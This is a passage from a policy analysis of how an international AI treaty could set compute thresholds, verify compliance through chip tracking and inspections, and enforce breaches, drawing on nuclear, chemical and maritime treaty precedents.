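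The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the full amount of new production and let other users draw on the stockpile. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that this violated the parties' decisions and was therefore illegal. The stockpile appeared to be at least as large as the American allowance for the year.

The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph and Edwards, 2006) held that the decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The protocol said only that the parties would agree on critical uses, which Judge Randolph called an "agreement to agree". He wrote that if the members of a treaty on saving fuel later settled on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that this had changed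 American law.

Randolph added that the opposite answer would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The court avoided ruling on this by reading the decisions as political commitments, for governments to enforce through negotiation. Edwards stressed in his concurrence that the holding was narrow. A note in the *American Journal of International Law*, also titled *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), likewise treats the constitutional remarks as dicta, comments that the court did not need for its decision. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, questions whether such decisions are only political commitments. A rule that American courts will not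 enforce can still bind the United States towards other governments.

The ruling did not weaken adjustments, because both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments. When Congress put the protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990, it defined the protocol to include adjustments by the parties. But in 1998 it told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule "not more stringent than" the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October that year. If the parties had later voted for a faster phase-out, the EPA would apparently have needed a new law to apply it.

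This is an awkward precedent for an AI treaty. Suppose a treaty body lowered the compute threshold under an article that only required it to "decide" the number. The United States might have a duty to other governments to apply the new figure, while an American developer could ignore it under American law. The treaty should therefore state that changes to the threshold bind the parties, and each party's own statute should adopt those changes in advance. The court did not decide whether Congress may validly adopt future changes in advance for a rule this important.

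Governments can also raise the consent objection before a rule is adopted, as they have in the IMO since 2025. A draft amendment to an annex of MARPOL, the IMO's convention on pollution from ships, would set a fuel standard for ships and charge them for emissions above a limit. MARPOL normally uses tacit acceptance, and PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) says the rules would take effect 16 months after adoption. A committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16.

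Several governments thought that a charge on emissions went beyond MARPOL's purpose. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, reports that the IMO's lawyers considered the charge permissible if the parties decided to allow it. When the committee met to adopt the rules in October 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed switching to explicit acceptance, under which silence would count as a refusal. Professional Mariner's *IMO delays adoption of Net-Zero Framework for one year* reports that the Trump administration had threatened supporters of the plan with tariffs and sanctions.

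The committee postponed the decision for a year by 57 votes to 49 (DNV, *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*), then postponed it again in early December 2026 (WSOC-TV, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026). Tacit acceptance saves time only after states have agreed to adopt a change. The dispute also suggests that governments will contest the procedure itself once others use it for what looks like a new bargain.

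### Making quick changes acceptable

Drafters can partly answer the consent objection by giving states a right to object. The SOLAS version would not suit a compute threshold, because it lets a state opt out. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a better model, under which an AI council could adopt a new threshold and an objection within 30 days would send it to a meeting of all the parties. Russia's objection under that convention in April 2019 caused a long delay, mainly because the next regular Conference was in November. Requiring a special meeting within another month would remove most of that delay. Some published AI treaty drafts also allow emergency changes to their thresholds.

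Legislatures can more easily agree in advance to a delegated power if it is narrow. The Montreal parties can change how much of a listed substance states may use without a new ratification, but they cannot add a substance that way. An AI treaty could let its council change only the number of FLOP, and only within a yearly limit. The limit matters because the Montreal parties' power over "the amount" had none, which let them turn a cut into a ban in the London adjustments.

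Double majorities protect groups of states that would otherwise lose every vote. For AI, the obvious groups are the countries that host frontier developers and all the rest. But if the first group contains only the United States and China, a majority requires both, so each has a veto. If it contains five countries, any three can outvote the other two. The definition of a host country would therefore determine whether the two leading states could block a lower threshold, and they would negotiate it with that in mind. A test like the one for ships, weighted by each country's share of the world's AI computing power, could favour the United States even more, since it probably has over half.

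Expiry dates would reassure states that a mistake is not permanent. The Montreal Protocol's parties used them for methyl bromide exemptions, approving those for 2005 and 2006 separately. But an expiry date on a compute threshold could do harm. If algorithms improved sixfold each year and a lower threshold lapsed after two years, the old threshold would return 36 times weaker than when the parties replaced it. Putting the expiry date on the council's power to make quick changes would be safer. When that power expired, the latest threshold would stay in force, but the council could not change it again until the parties renewed its mandate.

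The parties could also reduce the number of contested decisions by writing a schedule into the annex at the start, as the Montreal Protocol did with its first cuts. A threshold that began at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell sixfold each year would reach about 2.8 × 10²² after two years, and legislatures would have approved the whole path when they ratified. If algorithms improved only threefold each year, the threshold would be four times stricter than intended after those two years, so the council would need the power to slow the schedule as well as speed it up.

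## Writing rules that inspectors can check

A compute threshold is of little use unless other governments can tell when a developer has crossed it, and that depends partly on how the drafters word the rule. In *Regime design matters*, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1994) compared two sets of MARPOL rules on oil pollution from ships. One set limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and the other required tankers to carry certain equipment. Both applied to the same countries over the same period, and owners had strong economic reasons to break either. Compliance with the equipment rules was much higher.

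### Why tankers obeyed one rule and broke the other

After a tanker delivered its oil, the crew used to fill some of its tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out the others with more seawater. They then pumped the oily mixture overboard before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, a teaching case on the same treaty, puts the residue at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tonnes for an average tanker. Across the world's fleet, this came to at least a million tonnes a year.

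MARPOL set three limits on oil discharges from ships. Within 50 miles of a coast, a discharge could not leave a visible trace of oil. Farther out, a ship could release no more than 60 litres per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a whole voyage in ballast. For a ship that could carry 100,000 tonnes, the voyage limit was less than seven tonnes.

The equipment rules covered two systems for tankers. Segregated ballast tanks never hold oil, so the water in them stays clean, and crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of these systems, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both. By 1991, more than nine in ten tankers in each group had the required equipment. By contrast, surveys in the 1970s had found average discharges several times the legal limit, with independent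 shipowners doing much worse than oil companies.

Cost does not explain this result. Segregated tanks added $5 million to a tanker's price and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and the owner got nothing in return. Careful handling of the residue could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage, although much of that benefit went to the cargo's owner, who was often not the shipowner.

Who could check each rule, and what they could do about a breach, mattered more. A patrol aircraft might see an oil slick, but its crew could rarely measure litres per mile, and only the ship's country of registration could prosecute a breach of that limit. Inspectors in oil-exporting countries could check the voyage limit, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue. But those countries had little reason to delay their customers. The equipment was much easier to check, since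 inspectors in any port could look for it and detain a ship that lacked it. Shipyards and the private societies that certify ships for insurers also had to follow the rules, so an owner would have struggled to get an illegal tanker built, certified and insured.

Ships continued to pollute the seas with oil despite high compliance. In 2002 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cited an estimate that ships illegally discharged more than eight times as much oil in routine operations each year as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled in 1989. Crews can also disable equipment after it is installed. According to Riviera's *A pattern of oily water separator tampering across USCG reports*, an article in the shipping press, port inspectors now routinely train to find hidden pipes that bypass a ship's oil filters. A rule about equipment therefore needs later checks that the equipment still works.

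### Nuclear safeguards step by step

The IAEA's safeguards also depend on things inspectors can count, weigh and look at. A state without nuclear weapons first declares what nuclear material it has, where the material is and the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors visit each plant to confirm the design, because the layout determines where material could leave.

The plant's operator then keeps accounts, and the state reports changes to the agency. The operator periodically measures everything on the site and compares the total with the records:

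material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant only stores sealed fuel rods, staff can count them, and the difference between the count and the records should be zero. At a plant that dissolves spent fuel or handles powder, the difference is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement contains some error.

At a large plant this error can hide a large loss. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the standard error in its annual balance is 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it is at least about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kilograms. This is 33 times the eight kilograms that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Critics have long argued that safeguards at such plants cannot meet the goals set for them.

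Seals and cameras partly make up for this weakness. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records movements in a storage area, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. During inspections, they compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. The agency then evaluates all the information it has on the country and publishes its conclusions once a year. In its guidance, the IAEA promises "credible assurances" rather than absolute ones.

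The agency uses significant quantities and detection goals to decide how intensively to inspect. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. A detection goal is the time within which inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing. The agency bases these goals on conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The table gives the traditional detection goals for countries where the agency has not been able to rule out undeclared material.

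| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unused compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

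The time goal for detecting a loss of metal is longer than the time needed to make the metal into parts, so a state could in theory finish the parts before inspectors noticed. A one-week goal would have required far more inspections than governments were likely to accept or pay for.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

These measures mainly check what a state has declared. Iraq had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that earlier inspectors had not entered. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat safeguards before 1991 as a separate stage in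 the system's history.

The agency already had the right to make sure that safeguards covered all of a country's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, but it lacked a good way of finding undeclared material. In 1993 it started Programme 93+2, a project to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could adopt some of the proposed measures itself under existing agreements. The rest needed new legal authority from states, and the Board of Governors put them into the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997.

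A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must declare its uranium mines, certain research on the fuel cycle, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and every building on a nuclear site, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away.

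In 1999 the agency first used these powers to conclude that all of one country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. But each state has to consent to the protocol separately, and some with significant nuclear programmes have refused. The original text of an AI treaty should include a right to look for undeclared activity, since governments may not agree to add one later.

### Inspecting chemical plants without taking their secrets

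The Chemical Weapons Convention, completed in 1992, included such a right from the start. Its Verification Annex has separate rules for weapons sites and for the chemical industry. Inspectors visit declared industrial sites to check whether the declarations are accurate. They give 48 hours' notice at plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals and 120 hours' notice at plants that handle Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals. No state has to accept more than 20 inspections a year at Schedule 3 and unlisted chemical plants combined.

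Between April 1997 and June 2014, OPCW inspectors carried out over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries. They visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared. Governments had prepared by running trial inspections at real plants from the late 1980s, while they were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Confidentiality Annex limits what the OPCW may learn and keep. The organisation may ask only for the information it needs, and must classify sensitive material and restrict which staff can see it. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. A separate commission handles disputes between the organisation and a state over alleged leaks. These rules protect companies, because an inspector who understands a production process well enough to judge it could also describe it to a competitor.

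For a challenge inspection, the OPCW may go to any location in another party's territory, whether or not the state has declared it. The procedure runs to a strict timetable:

1. The party that suspects a breach sends its request to the director-general and the Executive Council, and names the site.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority of all its members. The inspected state cannot refuse.
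3. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of arrival.
4. The team can begin watching traffic leaving the site while the two sides negotiate access. It must get inside within 108 hours of landing.
5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it.

Once the team is inside, managed access lets the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff may cover equipment, remove papers and switch off computers. They can ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them, or to set the inspection instruments to report only whether relevant chemicals are present. If the state withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

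No party requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 24 years, and none appears to have done so since. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years without requesting one. Governments may fear that a request will reveal their intelligence sources, provoke a request in return or embarrass them if inspectors find nothing. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have used the procedure after the Douma attack of April 2018 instead of launching air strikes a week later.

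The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody can measure this effect. After so long without a request, even a well-founded one would look like a hostile act. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by requiring a few short-notice visits every year, with sites chosen partly by lot, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

### The biological convention's gap

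The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspections. Since 1987 its parties have exchanged annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but many parties do not submit them and no treaty body verifies the contents. In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol with compulsory declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined violators and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk, and the talks collapsed.

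The first American objection was serious. A few vials of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, and the equipment that produces vaccines can also produce pathogens, so inspectors have no equivalent of the missing eight kilograms to look for. But the secret Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at many sites, so regular visits and interviews would at least have made it harder to hide.

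### What an AI treaty could declare and count

AI partly resembles both cases. A trained model is as easy to copy as bacteria are to grow, but training a frontier model takes large numbers of scarce chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys methods inspectors might use to check where the chips are, whether known chips are taking part in a large training run, and whether a model under evaluation is the one its developer says it is. The paper is by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

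Inspectors would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow the chips from the factory. In the simplest method, inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. This could start immediately if governments allowed it.

A second method would use signals from each chip to help prove its location. A server in a known place would send the chip a message, the chip would sign a reply with a secret key, and the server would time the exchange. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds would put the chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. More servers in different places would give a more precise location. Inspectors wouldn't need to enter the building, but the chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

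Inspectors need to know what chips are being used for as well as where they are. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe an accounting method in which a data centre keeps a register of its computing jobs. Inspectors would re-run a sample of these jobs in a separate facility that all sides trust, and compare the results with the register. This is meant to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

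Measurement error, already a problem in nuclear inspections, is a severe one here. Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 H100 chips and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of its work over a year. The unexplained 5 per cent is equivalent to a year's work by 5,000 chips. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for six training runs at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would need much more accurate accounts or another way to rule out a large run.

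A treaty could instead limit the connections between groups of chips. A data centre might keep fast links within a group of 128 chips but allow only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text from a finished model to users, but it would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large shared training run. Scher and Thiergart think minor modifications to existing technology would probably be enough, and that inspectors could check the links without seeing any code. This is the closest AI equivalent to the segregated ballast tank, since inspectors would examine a physical feature instead of trying to reconstruct past behaviour.

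Other activities are much harder to detect. A discovery that makes training more efficient may need only a few researchers and a modest number of chips, so counting hardware would not reveal it. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that a treaty might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. A rule on how people use finished models would be even harder to verify, because inspectors would have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart's most promising answer is to secure models so well that no copy leaves a monitored data centre.

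### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Each, when complete, is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that one failure would not defeat the whole system. The paper covers only large-scale computing, defined as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. It is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and it draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

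| Layer | How it would work | Readiness and main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some features are common already, but insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that all sides have vetted copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, though the strongest versions need new hardware |
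| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters and similar devices help to estimate total computing, and a trusted facility repeats samples of the work | Has unsolved technical problems and needs new facilities |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected private channel | Ready to introduce, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Simple and well tried, but people may lie successfully |
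| National intelligence | Governments use their own human and electronic sources | In use already, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They call for investment, pilot programmes and tests in which specialists try to defeat the devices. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed would need years of research, but they thought one design that pairs a secure processor with an existing chip could be ready for testing and fitting in under two years.

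Both studies are still fairly optimistic. Scher and Thiergart consider verification of many agreements feasible even at short notice, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. The difficulty is political, since inspections would have to be most intrusive where the technology is least mature. A government that would accept a sealed meter beside its chips in 2030 might refuse to let foreign inspectors walk around the same building today.

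Baker and colleagues point out that a state may block an inspection to keep inspectors from finding a violation, and that the treaty could make the refusal itself a breach. Inspectors would then not have to prove what was happening inside the site. The wording would need to allow for real emergencies, such as a fire, and set a short deadline for a replacement visit.

Verification also cannot make up for a badly chosen rule. Inspectors might prove that a training run stayed below a threshold, or that a model scored below a limit on a test, without showing that the model was safe. The oil rules had the same problem, since almost every tanker had the right tanks but ships still polluted the sea. For now, the rules that are easiest to check are often only loosely related to the danger, so drafters should not choose a rule for its convenience alone.

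### Protecting models and code

AI inspections would threaten trade secrets more directly than chemical inspections do. A chemical inspector can often check compliance by testing a sample for a few substances, but an AI inspector may have to identify the model, training data and code a developer used, which are among the developer's most valuable assets. Someone who copied the model could use it without understanding how it worked.

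The technical proposals therefore try to let inspectors check confidential material without seeing it. Some chips already have a protected area, a trusted execution environment, in which only approved code can run. The developer could put its model there, the inspector could supply a test, and both could approve the program that runs the test on the model. The inspector would receive the result but not the model, and the developer would not see the test questions. This resembles the managed-access rule that lets a chemical instrument report only whether a relevant substance is present. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government, and that the tests are still immature.

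Samples of computing jobs need similar protection. Baker and colleagues propose small trusted facilities that both sides guard physically, so that neither could take data out without the other noticing. They also propose limiting inspections to large-scale computing and vetting monitoring devices closely. If a device could switch off chips as well as observe them, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Otherwise, a government might reasonably see the device as a way for foreigners to switch off chips in its own data centres.

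An AI treaty could also copy the ordinary legal protections in the Confidentiality Annex, such as a list of what inspectors may collect and secrecy duties that continue after they leave the job. These would be necessary but not enough, because a stolen model would give the thief the finished product, which is more than a former chemical inspector could reveal about a plant from memory.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

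Many proposals for AI verification start from nuclear safeguards, and the comparison is reasonable for hardware. Advanced chips and fissile material are both scarce physical goods that come from a small number of plants, and inspectors can count them. If inspectors recorded every chip at the factory, they could detect a missing shipment the same way they detect missing plutonium.

Nuclear-style safeguards work less well after a model has been trained, because a stolen model, unlike stolen plutonium, can be copied. Nuclear safeguards can also use the same "significant quantity" (roughly the amount of material needed for a bomb) for decades, because the physics of a bomb does not change. A compute threshold has to keep falling, so inspectors would have to watch a growing number of smaller sites to provide the same protection.

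Detection would also have to be much faster. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, and 100,000 can do it in three. An inspector who arrived a month after the run began would meet the IAEA's detection goal for plutonium, but would find a finished model that someone might already have copied. For the largest data centres, only continuous monitoring could detect a forbidden run in time to stop it, so the treaty would need permanent monitoring devices as well as visits.

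The biggest difference is which countries accept inspection. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer the IAEA. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusions for these five states covered only material in selected facilities. A similar arrangement for AI would inspect the countries with the fewest frontier developers most thoroughly and leave the two leaders, the United States and China, largely uninspected.

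START is the better precedent on this point, because the American and Soviet governments agreed to inspect each other's weapons. Washington and Beijing could begin by counting the chips at a few of each other's declared civilian data centres, using inspectors and cameras. They could add monitoring devices after specialists from both countries had tried to break them.

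## Referring breaches to a political body

Inspectors may find that a data centre's records do not match its chips, but under most treaties governments decide whether that counts as a breach and how to respond. The nuclear and chemical treaties use roughly the same procedure. Inspectors report to the head of their agency, a board of member states votes on whether the evidence amounts to non-compliance, and serious cases can go to the UN Security Council. The Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto the order.

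### From the inspector to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach "forthwith" and must report it to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for materials and equipment back. The agency's General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation.

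These penalties made more sense in the 1950s, when governments expected the agency to supply much of the world's nuclear fuel and equipment. They mean little to a state that builds its own plants, so the report to the Security Council is the step that matters.

The Board has 35 members and can make a finding by a simple majority, with no vetoes. Under the standard safeguards agreement, it can report a state when the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted to weapons, even without proof of diversion. This puts pressure on the state to explain itself. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a board act when a government could not account for its chips, even if nobody had found the training run.

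But the statute does not define non-compliance or set a deadline for the report, so the Board has wide discretion. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counts only six cases of non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

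Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention handles breaches in several steps. The OPCW's Executive Council first asks the state to correct the problem by a set date. If the state fails to, the Conference of all parties may suspend its rights under the Convention. Where a banned activity could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend that the parties take collective measures, and in especially grave cases it must bring the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly. As with changes to the chemical schedules, a two-thirds vote is enough, so no single government can block a decision. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the Convention with clearly dividing responsibilities among the OPCW's bodies.

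### Iran and the snapback clause

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, but put off reporting it to the Security Council while European governments negotiated. On 4 February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to make the report. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, 15 months after the finding, and tightened them three times by June 2010. Russia and China voted for all four rounds.

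In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the EU to limit its enrichment and accept wider inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that once the Council had lifted the sanctions, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. The solution is in paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231, which the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces:

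1. Any state in the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
3. If the Council did not adopt the resolution, its six earlier resolutions on Iran applied again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

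This clause, known as snapback, reversed the effect of the veto. A new sanctions resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto, so any permanent member can protect a state by blocking one. Under snapback, the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions relief, so a veto would end it. Britain could therefore have restored the sanctions even if the other 14 members had wanted to keep the relief.

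Russia and China accepted this for one country and for a limited time. The resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement took effect, and under its paragraph 27 the agreement sets no precedent. The restored sanctions also would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had signed lawfully while sanctions were lifted.

UN Security Council Resolution 2231 did not specify whether a state that left the Iran nuclear deal could still trigger snapback, the restoration of UN sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, on the grounds that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the 15 Council members disagreed, and the attempt failed. An AI treaty with a similar clause should specify whether a state that withdraws can still use it.

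Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism expired, citing Iran's breaches of the agreement's limits since 2019. On 19 September, four Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same vote a week later. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

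The relief fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so the Western vetoes made no difference. Without the clause, the relief would probably have continued, because Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions even if all nine opponents of relief had provided the nine votes needed to pass them.

The IAEA's own procedure was much slower. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The resolution also found that the case raised questions for the Security Council (summarised in UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2025), but the Board again postponed formally reporting Iran to the Council. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The Board voted to send the report only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with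 eight abstentions (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

To trigger snapback, the three European governments only had to state their belief that Iran had broken the 2015 agreement, and they did not need the Board's finding. This made the clause fast, but also easier for Iran's allies to dismiss as political. Requiring a finding by the inspectors first might have given the sanctions more authority, but Iran could then have delayed them by obstructing the inspections.

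### Sanctions without a working committee

Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. In a Council debate in March 2026, Russia argued that the United States and the three European governments had lost the right to use snapback by committing violations themselves, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. Both governments also hold that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and that its expiry ended the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme.

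Their objections have blocked much of the monitoring. Snapback revived a Council committee that oversees the sanctions, but the committee agrees its reports by consensus, and the dispute has held up the choice of a chair (Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). By September 2026 the committee had not met since its revival a year earlier, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the mandate for the committee's expert panel, although 11 members voted for it (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The United States also accuses Russia of breaking the sanctions, including by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, VOA reported.

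Snapback reversed the veto for only one decision. Choosing a chair and renewing the experts' mandate still needed consensus or an ordinary vote, so Russia and China could block the process at those steps. A drafter who copies the clause should make the staff, budget and reporting duties return automatically as well.

On 27 October 2026, the Council discussed the IAEA's report despite objections from Russia and China, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The two countries could not block the meeting because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes, but they could still veto any new measures.

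IAEA inspectors can no longer account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The agency estimates that before the attacks of June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survives. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency said that it had visited only the Bushehr power plant and could not rule out that declared material had gone missing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that, according to Iran's deputy foreign minister, inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war that began in February 2026 had ended permanently.

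The attacks are the main reason inspectors lack access, but political pressure seems to have contributed. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how to resume inspections. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution against Iran, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement void, according to the text of the agency's report on the Iranian site Tabnak. Resolution 2231 had recorded Iran's warning that it would stop carrying out the 2015 agreement if sanctions returned. The risk of such retaliation is another reason for an AI treaty to treat a refusal of entry as a breach.

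### North Korea and Syria

The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993 and again in February 2003, after the country expelled inspectors and announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. China, a neighbour and ally with a veto, had resisted sanctions in both cases. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, and 11 countries set up their own monitoring team outside the UN. France has mentioned that team as a possible model for Iran.

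The OPCW got further with Syria because it could act without the Security Council. A joint UN–OPCW team had found the Syrian government responsible for several chemical attacks, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017. In 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to give the OPCW the job of identifying attackers. The OPCW's new investigators reported in April 2020 reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017.

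The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, but Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. The penalty was mild and came four years after the attacks, and Syria still had not fully accounted for its chemical programme when rebels overthrew the government in December 2024. But Russia's veto could not stop the investigation from creating an official record of who had used the weapons.

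### When the only sanction is to stop complying

Treaties between two powers usually have no board to decide whether a party has breached them. Each side judges the other's compliance, and its main sanction is to stop complying itself. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows either party to suspend or end a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 ended after a dispute over compliance that nobody could settle. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The treaty's commission could act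 only by agreement, and its inspections had ended in 2001. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Just over two weeks later, the US military tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

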